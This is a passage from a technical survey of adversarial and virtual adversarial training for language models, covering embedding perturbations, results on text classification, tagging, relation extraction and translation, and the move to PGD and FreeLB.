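The output of a two-class classifier depends on the text through one number, the log-odds of the two classes, so the gradient of the divergence always lies along the gradient of the log-odds. $H$ therefore has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and one iteration finds its direction without assuming a large gap, apart from the small error of the finite step. The gradient of the correct label's log-probability lies along the same line, so on a two-class task such as classifying movie reviews, the virtual perturbation is either the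 ordinary adversarial one or its exact opposite.

It can be the opposite because $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$ has the same value for $r$ and $-r$. The logistic classifier in the earlier example had a score of 2 and weights of length 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the second-order formula gives a divergence of 0.118 in both directions along the weights. The true divergence is 0.168 if the step lowers the score to 0.5, and 0.082 if it raises the score to 3.5. The random starting vector $d$ determines which direction training uses, so about half the time a single iteration produces a perturbation that makes this classifier more confident instead of less.

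On such tasks, the virtual loss mainly makes it possible to use unlabelled text. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues illustrate how this can help using 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the boundary between the classes cut through clusters of unlabelled points, where moving a point slightly changed the output a lot. Penalising those changes pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and each cluster ended up with a single label. This would also help classify reviews if positive and negative ones form separate clusters in the model's representation.

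The extra computation is modest. Virtual adversarial training takes at most three pairs of forward and backward passes per update, one more than adversarial training. In a public re-implementation of Miyato and colleagues' experiments, training on IMDB took about 6 hours on one GPU with the adversarial loss and about 8 hours with the virtual adversarial loss. Pre-training the same network took about 30 hours.

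### Results on five datasets

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used an LSTM, a recurrent network with an internal memory that helps it carry information across long texts. It had 1,024 units and read each text from left to right, and a small layer on top turned its final state into class probabilities. Before training it to classify, they followed Andrew Dai and Quoc Le in training it as a language model, to predict the next word, on both the labelled and the unlabelled texts. Every model in the comparison used dropout on the embeddings and started from these pre-trained weights, so even the baseline had already benefited from the unlabelled texts.

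They tested on IMDB and on four other datasets. Elec contains Amazon reviews of electronics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains movie-review snippets of about 20 words. Both have two classes. DBpedia sorts Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, and RCV1 sorts Reuters news articles into 55 topics. All except DBpedia came with unlabelled text or, for Rotten Tomatoes, borrowed it from Amazon reviews. The test errors, in per cent, were:

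| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec | 24,792 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets, but by very different amounts. It removed 16% of the baseline's mistakes on IMDB and 4% on RCV1. On IMDB, virtual adversarial training reached an error of 5.91%. The best earlier result was 5.94%, from a more complicated network that read the text in both directions. The difference is seven or eight reviews out of 25,000, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow claim only to be on par. When their own network read in both directions, the error with virtual adversarial training stayed at 5.91%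 on IMDB but fell from 7.05% to 6.71% on RCV1, perhaps because some of the news texts are very long.

The virtual loss's advantage in the IMDB row may come partly from the 50,000 additional reviews it had to train on at this stage. On DBpedia, where both methods used the same texts, the difference was 0.03 points, or about 21 pages out of 70,000. The loss curves from training on IMDB also suggest that the extra reviews mattered. With the adversarial loss, the model eventually began to overfit even the task of resisting perturbations, because it was trained on them only around the labelled reviews. Its error on perturbed test reviews stayed low with the virtual loss.

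Results on images give some evidence that the virtual adversarial loss itself helps. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues trained every method on the same labelled MNIST digits, with ten runs each, and measured an average error of 0.708% for adversarial training under the L2 norm and 0.637% for the virtual version. The difference is about seven digits out of 10,000. MNIST has ten classes, so the two methods' perturbations need not lie along the same line.

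### Why random noise does less

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow call it "a common misconception" that adversarial training is just training on noisy examples. They tested the idea by replacing their perturbations of the embeddings with random Gaussian noise. On IMDB, noise on the labelled reviews gave an error of 7.20%, against 6.21% for the adversarial perturbation. Noise on the labelled and unlabelled reviews gave 6.78%, against 5.91% for the virtual adversarial perturbation. On DBpedia, noise gave an error of 0.85%, lower than the baseline but higher than both adversarial methods.

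As with images, the main reason is the number of dimensions. The first-order change in the loss is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The adversarial perturbation makes this cosine 1, while for a random direction in $n$ dimensions it is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For an average IMDB review, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 247, so random noise typically produces about 1/247 of the worst first-order change, and half the time it lowers the loss. Noise of length 5 has about the same first-order effect as a step of length 0.02 along the gradient. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, $\sqrt{n}$ is only 28.

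Random directions are even less effective for the virtual loss, because it depends on the square of the cosine. In a two-class task, a random perturbation produces on average only $1/n$ of the worst second-order divergence, or about 1/61,000.

On these figures, it is surprising that noise helped at all. It may have helped because of its size. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow describe scaling the noise on each word's embedding, so its total length over a whole review may have been far greater than that of the adversarial perturbation. Noise that large can also reach regions where the network curves, which neither calculation covers. Noise on all the reviews produced about 40% of the improvement that the virtual perturbation did (0.61 points out of 1.48), so part of the gain on IMDB did not depend on finding a bad direction.

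Miyato, Maeda and colleagues tested on MNIST whether training with random noise could match the virtual method if it used more samples. They averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every update, to make training about as steady as with the virtual perturbation, and they tuned the weight of the noise penalty. The noise-trained network still had a higher error, so the steadier gradient can't be the whole advantage of the virtual method.

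### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

On Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual loss alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the labelled snippets were too few and too short, so the virtual loss on unlabelled text outweighed the ordinary loss and training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. There were 9,596 labelled snippets and 7.9 million unlabelled reviews. The explanation is plausible because a classifier that gives every text the same probabilities has a virtual loss of zero, and only the labelled examples pull it away from that useless solution. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses the labels, lowered the error to 16.6%.

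Sato, Suzuki and colleagues re-implemented both methods in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), and the failure did not recur. On Rotten Tomatoes they measured error rates of 17.36% for the baseline, 15.84% for adversarial training and 14.26% for the virtual version, its largest improvement on any of their datasets. They used the same short snippets and the same kind of unlabelled Amazon reviews, so scarce labels and short texts can't alone explain the failure. Sato and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out data stopped improving, while Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained for a fixed number of steps. Early stopping could catch a model before the virtual loss dominates training, but nobody tested this. Chance may also have contributed, since the test sets had only 1,066 snippets and the difference between 17.9% and 19.1% is about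 13 of them.

### How well the IMDB result holds up

Several people repeated the IMDB experiment, with these test errors in per cent:

| Experiment | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2016) | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 |
| Public re-implementation | 6.62 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Sato and colleagues (2018) | 7.05 | 6.12 | 5.69 |
| Barham and Feizi (2019) | 7.31 | 6.42 | – |

Adversarial training lowered the error rate every time, by between 0.27 points (about 68 reviews) and 1.18 points (295 reviews). Most of that variation comes from the baselines, whose error rates ranged from 6.62% to 7.39%, while the adversarially trained models all fell between 6.12% and 6.42%. Adversarial training apparently helps less when the baseline is well tuned. The virtual version gave a more reliable improvement of at least 0.80 points, although the notes to the re-implementation also list a TensorFlow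 version whose error rate fell only to 6.40%.

These checks are not fully independent. The re-implementation relies on a pre-trained model from Motoki Sato's website, and *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) adapts Sato and colleagues' code. Barham and Feizi also kept the best of at least five runs for each model.

Barham and Feizi also trained a network without pre-training, and its error was 10.17%. Pre-training as a language model lowered the error by 2.86 percentage points, and adversarial training lowered it by another 0.89. In this set-up, pre-training on unlabelled text reduced the error about three times as much as adversarial training did.

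### "Good" moves away from "bad"

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow also looked at how the training changed the embeddings. They ranked words by cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". Both words are adjectives that fit in front of the same nouns, so language-model pre-training tends to give them similar embeddings, but this similarity is harmful for judging reviews.

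After adversarial training, "bad" was only the 19th-nearest word to "good", and after virtual adversarial training the 21st. The distance between them grew from 0.361 to about 0.46. "Good" fell from 4th to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Random noise had little effect, giving a distance of 0.377. The words nearest to "great" moved closer to it, but the weaker word "good" dropped from 3rd to 15th among them.

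Their explanation is that adversarial training prevents a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence. The model's score has to change by a certain amount between "good" and "bad", so moving the two words apart allows a gentler average slope and therefore a smaller gradient penalty. Normalisation fixes the overall spread of the embeddings, so the model cannot move all words apart, and it makes sense for words that call for the same answer to move closer together. However, the evidence is a few words that the authors picked, and they did not test whether the better-arranged embeddings caused the lower error.

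### A regulariser and nothing more

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow offered the method only as a regulariser, and did not claim that the "good" and "bad" result meant the model was harder to fool by changing words. They tested no attack on text. They measured robustness only by the loss on test reviews under perturbations of the embeddings, the same kind of change that the model had trained on.

Later studies of the perturbations support their caution. Sato and colleagues looked for the word that each perturbation most nearly pointed towards. In a sentence that mistakenly used "practise" instead of "play", the closest match was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". Barham and Feizi found that, at the radius that gave the best accuracy, a perturbed embedding usually stayed closer to its original word than to any other, so the perturbation did not turn one word into another.

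## 2017–2019: adoption across language tasks, and the reasons for it

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's method needs only a table of embeddings and a differentiable loss, and almost every neural language model has both. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers applied it to tagging, information extraction, translation and question answering, nearly always to raise scores on ordinary test data.

### Part-of-speech tagging in 27 languages

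The most thorough of these studies is on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) starts from a strong tagger with an embedding for each word and each character. Two LSTMs process the sentence, one in each direction, and a final layer selects the best tag sequence as a whole, so each word's tag affects those of its neighbours.

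They perturbed all the word and character embeddings of a sentence with one FGM step and minimised an equal mix of the clean and perturbed losses. They normalised the embeddings in the baseline too, so normalisation can't explain the difference between the two models. They set the radius to

$$\varepsilon = \alpha\sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates in the sentence. Each coordinate has a variance of 1, so $\alpha$ is the typical change to a coordinate, in standard deviations, if the perturbation is spread evenly. Unlike a fixed radius, this rule gives the words of short and long sentences the same budget. They tried five values per dataset and settled on 0.01 for English newspaper text and for Spanish, and on 0.05 everywhere else. By the same measure, Miyato and his co-authors' radius of 5 comes to about 0.02 on an average movie review.

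On articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, accuracy rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, or about 52 more correct words out of 129,654 in the test set. On the Universal Dependencies collection of annotated texts, it rose in all 27 languages, by 0.23 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.04 points in Italian to 0.86 in Finnish.

Yasunaga and his co-authors stress the benefit for languages with little training data. Adversarial training produced an average gain of 0.35 points in the six languages with fewer than 60,000 training words, against 0.20 in the other 21. But the baseline taggers also made far more mistakes in those six languages. Adversarial training removed about 4% of the baseline's errors there and 5.6% in the others, so by this measure it was not more effective where data was scarce. A learning curve for Romanian, one of the six, is better evidence for their view. The baseline's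 loss on held-out text began to rise after 1,000 iterations, while the adversarially trained model kept improving until about 2,500.

They also sorted the test words by how often each occurs in the training text, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Occurrences in training | English words | Baseline | Adversarial | French words | Baseline | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,240 | 92.25 | 92.01 | 356 | 87.64 | 87.92 |
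| 1–10 | 7,687 | 95.36 | 95.52 | 839 | 94.05 | 94.88 |
| 10–100 | 20,908 | 96.03 | 96.10 | 1,492 | 94.03 | 94.03 |
| Over 100 | 97,819 | 98.19 | 98.23 | 4,523 | 98.43 | 98.50 |

Yasunaga and colleagues claim better accuracy on "rare/unseen words" in their abstract, but their results support this only for rare words. Accuracy rose most on rare words in both languages, although the French gain of 0.83 points amounts to seven words. On English words that never occur in training, the adversarially trained tagger did slightly worse, tagging about eight fewer words correctly. Yasunaga and colleagues acknowledge this in the text, and suggest that the method helps a model learn words it has seen a few times but provides no information about words it has never seen.

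Tagging accuracy did improve on words next to unseen words, from 97.76% to 98.06% in English (about 19 more words correct) and from 95.08% to 95.37% in French (two more). That makes sense if training on perturbed sentences teaches the tagger to rely less on any one neighbouring word.

Small gains per word can matter more for whole sentences, because a single wrong tag can cause errors in a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. The share of English sentences without any tagging error rose from 59.08% to 59.61%. With the new tags, a French parser attached 80.55% of words correctly instead of 80.36%. Perfect tags would have given 80.75%, so the better tagger closed about half the gap. For English, with one widely used parser, it closed only about 4% of the gap.

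They also measured the average cosine similarity between words with the same part of speech, which helps test the idea that adversarial training works by clustering the embeddings more tightly. In English the similarity was 0.359 before training, 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training, so ordinary training alone produced nearly all of the increase. The similarity kept rising as $\alpha$ increased to 0.1, well past the value that gave the best tagging, so tighter clustering doesn't reliably mean better tagging, at least in this task.

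Adversarial training also improved the same tagger when it was retrained for two related tasks. Its F1 score rose from 95.18 to 95.25 for dividing sentences into phrases and from 91.22 to 91.56 for finding names. F1 combines the share of the tagger's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

### Entities and the relations between them

Relation extraction finds facts in text, such as that a person named Smith lives in California. Wu, Bamman and Russell (2017), in *Adversarial Training for Relation Extraction*, were among the first after Miyato and his co-authors to use the embedding step. Each label in their data applies to a group of sentences that mention the same two entities, without showing which sentence expresses the relation. They report higher precision on two datasets, with both convolutional and recurrent networks.

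Within a year, *Denoising Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (2018) pointed out that these perturbed inputs need not correspond to any real sentence, and trained against real sentences from the dataset instead. This objection matters only if the aim is to prepare a model for hard real sentences.

Bekoulis, Deleu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction*, trained one network to find the entities and the relations together. They perturbed the combined word and character representation of each word, used the radius rule from the tagging study, and added the loss on the perturbed sentence to the ordinary loss. The scores below average the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations, under the strictest scoring used for each dataset:

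| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| ACE04 (news) | 64.15 | 64.54 |
| CoNLL04 (news) | 72.04 | 72.78 |
| DREC (Dutch property advertisements) | 66.83 | 67.58 |
| ADE (side effects of drugs) | 80.49 | 81.13 |

Adversarial training improved relation extraction more than entity recognition on three of the four datasets. In a separate test on CoNLL04, where the network was given the entity boundaries and only had to classify the entities, adversarial training lowered its entity score from 93.26 to 93.04. Larger perturbations consistently reduced performance in early trials, which Bekoulis and colleagues attributed to noise changing the content of the sentence.

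To find interactions between proteins, Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020) built on the same step in *Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature*, using several adversarial examples instead of one and adding unlabelled text.

### Translation

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation word by word, taking the words written so far as input. Each has its own embeddings, so the perturbation can be added to either or both. In *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) tried all three options on transcribed talks, with about 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, and averaged every result over five trained models.

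For English to German, a transformer without any perturbation scored 29.15 on the 2013 test set and 25.19 on the 2014 one. The perturbations changed those scores as follows:

| Perturbed embeddings | Adversarial, 2013 | Adversarial, 2014 | Virtual, 2013 | Virtual, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | −0.11 | −0.03 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Decoder | −0.20 | +0.56 | +0.47 | +0.69 |
| Both | +0.46 | +0.59 | +0.98 | +0.87 |

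The most direct copy of the 2016 method, an adversarial perturbation of the input text, did not improve the transformer. It did improve an older LSTM model, by 1.00 and 0.92 points, so a gain on one architecture does not guarantee a gain on another. The virtual version improved the transformer in every case, even without unlabelled text to learn from. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono connect the difference to label leaking, a problem that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues described for images. A perturbation computed from the correct answer can contain information about that answer, which a model can learn to exploit.

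Virtual adversarial training with both sets of embeddings perturbed improved the transformer on all eight tests (four translation directions, two test sets each) by 0.69 to 1.22 points. The gains grew to between 0.85 and 1.67 points when the training data was enlarged by back-translation, in which a model translates monolingual text to produce extra sentence pairs.

### A worst case that needs no approximation

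Language models predict the next word, and Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, found a place in them where the inner maximisation has an exact solution. The network summarises the words so far in a vector $h$. Each word $j$ in the vocabulary has an output embedding $w_j$ and receives the score $w_j^\top h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an adversary may move the output embedding of the correct word $i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the L2 norm. The probability of the correct word falls whenever its score falls, so the adversary minimises $(w_i + \delta)^\top h$. The solution is

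$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2},$$

which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|h\|_2$. This has the form of the fast gradient method, but it is exact at any radius, because the score is linear in $\delta$. It also costs almost nothing, since the network computes $h$ anyway.

The perturbation pushes word embeddings apart, because a word can score higher than all others under attack only if its embedding is more than $\varepsilon$ away from each of theirs. Otherwise, the adversary can move the correct word's embedding onto another word's, and the correct word can at best tie. Wang and colleagues also found, as Miyato and others had, that the perturbation has to be treated as a constant during the update. When they differentiated through $\varepsilon\|h\|_2$, the training error diverged within a few epochs.

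A language model with a perplexity of 57 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely words. Adversarial training lowered perplexity from 57.30 to 55.01 on the Penn Treebank, from 65.80 to 61.56 on WikiText-2, and from 33.0 to 31.6 on WikiText-103, which has about fifty times as much text as WikiText-2. In English-to-German translation, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, it improved two transformers by 1.13 and 1.12 BLEU points.

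Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from random noise rather than adversarial training. Wang and his co-authors also added Gaussian noise to the input embeddings, fading it out during training, because this made their model converge faster. They don't report a baseline with the noise alone.

### On top of pretrained models

In 2018 and 2019, researchers moved from LSTMs to large transformers pretrained on huge amounts of text, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and continued to apply the adversarial step to word embeddings. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes an entry by ZhuiYi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, to the public leaderboard of CoQA, a set of conversations in which each question depends on the earlier ones. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa with the ordinary loss plus an adversarial and a virtual adversarial loss. Their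 formula normalises each word's gradient separately, so each word moves by the full radius instead of sharing it with the rest of the text.

Ju and colleagues added their improvements one at a time. On the development set, adversarial training raised F1 from 90.0 to 90.7, the largest gain of four steps that together took a single model from 89.5 to 91.3. On the test set, that model scored 90.4, 2.6 points above the previous best single model and above the human score of 88.8. The 0.7-point gain comes from the two adversarial losses combined, and they do not separate the losses' effects.

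*Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT* (2020) applies the method to reviews that judge several features of a product. It reports improvements in finding the features and in classifying the opinion on each, both for ordinary BERT and for a version further trained on reviews.

### Perturbations that point at real words

When Sato and colleagues repeated the movie-review experiment in 2018, they mainly wanted perturbations that people could read. For each word in a text, they took its ten nearest neighbours in embedding space and computed the unit vector $d_k$ that points from the word to neighbour $k$. The perturbation of the word is a weighted sum of these directions,

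$$r = \sum_{k} a_k d_k,$$

and the method searches for the worst weights instead of the worst perturbation. The linear approximation works as before. At $r = 0$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_k$ is $g^\top d_k$, where $g$ is the gradient at the word, so each weight is proportional to how far the gradient points towards that neighbour. If $g^\top d_k$ is 0.6 for the direction from "better" to "worse" and −0.2 for the direction from "better" to "best", the perturbation moves "better" towards "worse" and, a third as far, away from "best".

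Each perturbation was interpreted by picking the neighbouring word with the largest weight. In a positive review, the perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". This is easy to understand, but it also shows a difficulty with the whole approach. The training target remains "positive" while the word moves towards its opposite, so the perturbation has to stay small for the target to be correct.

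They expected the restriction to cost accuracy, since it leaves the perturbation of each word only ten directions out of 256. Mostly it didn't. The test errors for classification were, in per cent:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Restricted adversarial | Virtual | Restricted virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 | 5.69 | 5.66 |
| Elec | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.18 |
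| RCV1 | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 | 11.80 | 11.68 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 | 14.26 | 14.12 |
| DBpedia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On IMDB the restriction made a negligible difference of about ten reviews. It helped on Elec and RCV1, although the RCV1 baseline was weak because there was too little computing power for pre-training. On DBpedia the restricted adversarial version did worse than no adversarial training at all. Another task was finding grammatical errors in learners' English, scored by $F_{0.5}$, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. The score rose from 39.21 to 42.28 with ordinary adversarial training and to 42.26 with the restricted kind.

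A stricter version, which moved each word only towards its single worst neighbour, had an IMDB error of 6.64%, losing more than half of the improvement. The perturbation that trains well is a blend of ten directions, and the word people use to interpret it represents only the largest of them.

### Why researchers adopted it

Adopters most often cite better scores, followed by simplicity. Sato and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that the method has a "surprisingly small calculation cost" and needs no additional architecture, because it uses a gradient that training software can already compute. They contrasted it with methods that alter the text itself, which depended on human knowledge, dictionaries or exhaustive search. Wang and his co-authors likewise recommend their version as a drop-in replacement for the usual softmax.

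A small shift in the embeddings leaves every label in place. This advantage may have mattered as much in tagging and extraction, though the adopters do not state it explicitly. Replacing a word in a sentence can change the correct tags or the relation the sentence expresses, and then someone has to label it again.

The claim that the method adds only one setting to tune is roughly true. The tagging and joint-extraction studies tuned the radius and weighted the two losses equally. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono set both the radius and the weight of the extra loss to 1 throughout, and report that virtual adversarial training needed no heavy search. But their results show that the choice of where to put the perturbation also matters. Normalising the embeddings proved optional. In *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov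 (2019) left it out because it lowered accuracy in their first experiments.

One extra pair of passes doubles the work of an update, and a regularised model can also need more updates. Sachan and colleagues combined the ordinary, adversarial and virtual losses with a fourth that rewards confident predictions, and also used unlabelled text. Training on IMDB then took about 45 epochs of 20 minutes, or 15 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the ordinary loss alone. This is an extreme case because it used four losses and twice as many texts. Still, *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models* (2022) presents reducing the overhead to under 20% of the baseline's training time as progress, so not everyone considered doubling the time negligible.

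The method also combined well with pretraining, since it starts from whatever weights the model already has. The gains in question answering and sentiment analysis came from adding it to RoBERTa and BERT. It also helped without language-model pretraining. Sachan and his co-authors used only pretrained word embeddings, and the adversarial loss alone reduced their IMDB error from 6.43% to 5.96%, or about 118 fewer misclassified reviews.

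I would put less weight on the idea that the method is mainly useful for small datasets.

The tagging results support the idea that adversarial training helps more when training data is scarce, but only if the gains are measured in absolute terms. In translation, the gains grew when back-translation enlarged the training data, and in language modelling they persisted with fifty times as much text. Bekoulis and his co-authors suspected that the benefit was linked to dataset size, but left the question for future work.

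Public code probably helped as well, though this is an inference, since none of the adopters gives it as a reason. At least five of the groups released their code (for joint extraction, readable perturbations, translation, language modelling and the mixed loss), and Barham and Feizi adapted one of those releases in 2019.

### Random seeds, random noise and robustness

Most of these gains are under one point, and scores can also vary between runs of the same network because each run starts from different random weights. Only the tagging and translation studies used repeated runs to account for this. Bekoulis and his co-authors averaged over several splits of the data on most of their datasets, which serves a similar purpose. The studies of readable perturbations, language modelling, question answering and the mixed loss give single figures.

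For tagging, Yasunaga and his co-authors trained each model three times and report that every gain is significant at the 5% level in a t-test. If they used the standard two-sided test for independent runs, a gain must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant. The English gain of 0.04 points would then require a standard deviation below 0.018 points, or about 23 words. That would be very little variation between runs. The rise in accuracy in all 27 languages is stronger evidence. If adversarial training made no difference, this result would be about as likely as 27 heads in a row. The effect is almost certainly real, but small on most of these languages.

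In the translation experiments, perturbing only the decoder's embeddings lowered the transformer's score by 0.20 points on one test set and raised it by 0.56 on the other, even though each score was averaged over five models. A single gain of half a point is therefore weak evidence that a particular configuration helps. The virtual version raised the score in all eight comparisons, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

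Only the 2018 study by Sato and his co-authors compared adversarial perturbations with random ones. On IMDB, random perturbations of the labelled reviews lowered the error from 7.05% to 6.74%, a third of the reduction that adversarial perturbations achieved. In detecting grammatical errors, random perturbations produced 0.69 points of the 3.07-point gain. The gradient direction clearly matters in those two tasks. For tagging, joint extraction, translation and question answering, nobody in these studies measured how much of the gain random perturbations would have produced, and a third of a 0.4-point gain would be hard to detect.

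None of the seven studies measured accuracy under attack, although several describe their models as more robust. Yasunaga and his co-authors use the word for better tagging of rare words and the words next to them. Ju and his co-authors list robustness to perturbations among the benefits but report only scores on unaltered questions. Burst, in the 2019 overview, also wrote that perturbed embeddings make models more robust. Sato and his co-authors' 2018 study came closest to testing an attack, with a handful of altered sentences. They took the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the nearby word in embedding space that the perturbation pointed to. In one scathing movie review, changing "this" to "that" switched a trained model's prediction from negative to positive.

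## 2019–2023: pretrained transformers and more costly approximations

In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors tested their defence only against the one-step attack they had trained on. Larger image models trained this way later showed almost no resistance to multi-step attacks, and image researchers replaced the single step with a longer search. Language researchers adopted the longer search in 2019, mainly because they hoped a better approximation of the worst case would further raise scores on ordinary test data.

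### How one-step training failed on images

The first large-scale test used ImageNet, a photograph collection far larger than MNIST or CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a convolutional network on it and replaced half the images in every batch with one-step adversarial versions. They used a variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it does not need the correct label. They drew a new radius for each image because networks trained at one fixed radius resisted only perturbations of that size.

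At a radius of 16 brightness levels out of 255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. But when the attack repeated the same kind of step many times, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. Training on the multi-step examples did not help either, and the researchers suspected that success would take a much larger network.

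Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points, although it had raised it on MNIST and IMDB. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a model overfits a small dataset, but that ImageNet models already struggle to fit their training data. On this view, the method is well suited to fine-tuning a huge pretrained model on a few thousand sentences.

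Networks trained with ordinary FGSM became more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones because of label leaking, which Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono later suspected in machine translation. Label leaking had also affected the 2014 MNIST network on 79 of 10,000 test images, but nobody had noticed because the network's other errors hid it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why a network that is robust to one-step attacks may not be robust to attacks with several steps. One-step training minimises the loss at the point that the linear approximation selects. A network can make that loss small either by resisting every perturbation within the radius or by curving its loss so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer points to a harmful perturbation. Both solutions reduce the training loss equally.

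The network from the ImageNet experiment had taken the second route at least in part. On 1,000 test images, a one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack after ordinary training, but only 7% after adversarial training. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss can't explain this.

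Attacks that avoid the misleading gradient worked better. One-step examples computed on a different, undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 36.3% of the time, versus 26.6% for examples computed from its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also found that taking a small random step before the gradient step made the attack stronger. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden form of this failure.

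### Repeating the linear approximation

Mądry and colleagues trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), which applies the linear approximation again at every new point. Suppose the search has reached the perturbation $\delta_t$, where the loss has gradient $g_t$. For a further small move $s$,

$$L(x + \delta_t + s) \approx L(x + \delta_t) + g_t^\top s.$$

The best move of length $\alpha$ under the L2 norm is $\alpha g_t / \|g_t\|_2$, which is simply FGM with a shorter radius. The search adds this move and, if the total exceeds the radius $\varepsilon$, returns to the nearest permitted perturbation:

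$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ shortens the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ under the L2 norm. Under the max norm, each step uses the signs of the gradient's coordinates, and the projection clips every coordinate of the perturbation to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose the radius is 1, the step size is 0.6, and the gradient points along the first of two coordinates at the start but along the second everywhere else. FGM moves straight to (1, 0). PGD moves to (0.6, 0), then to (0.6, 0.6), and then to (0.6, 1.2), which is outside the radius, so it scales the point back to (0.45, 0.89). PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can correct its direction, and the linear approximation only has to be good over one short step at a time.

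Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so an update with $K$ steps takes $K$ pairs of passes to find the perturbation and one more to train on it. Ordinary training takes one pair, and FGM takes two. Mądry and his co-authors used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, or 8 and 41 pairs of passes per update. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports scaling this training to ImageNet for the first time, using 53 machines with one high-end graphics card each.

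The extra computation in PGD training made networks more robust. The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack, while networks trained with FGSM at the same radius showed no resistance to PGD. On clean images, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that at small radii the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations, so whether one-step training fails depends on the radius.

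Their work also supports treating the perturbation as a constant during the parameter update. According to Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, this gives a valid downhill direction for the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is exactly the worst one. Neural networks don't fully meet either condition, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

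### FreeLB

PGD wastes information when it is used for training. The backward pass at each step can supply the parameter gradient at almost no extra cost, but PGD discards it at every point except the last. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, keep all of these gradients. For each batch of texts, with embeddings $X$, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$. Each of its $N$ coordinates is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so its L2 length is about $0.58\varepsilon$.
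2. Run the network forward and backward on the perturbed embeddings, which gives gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation.
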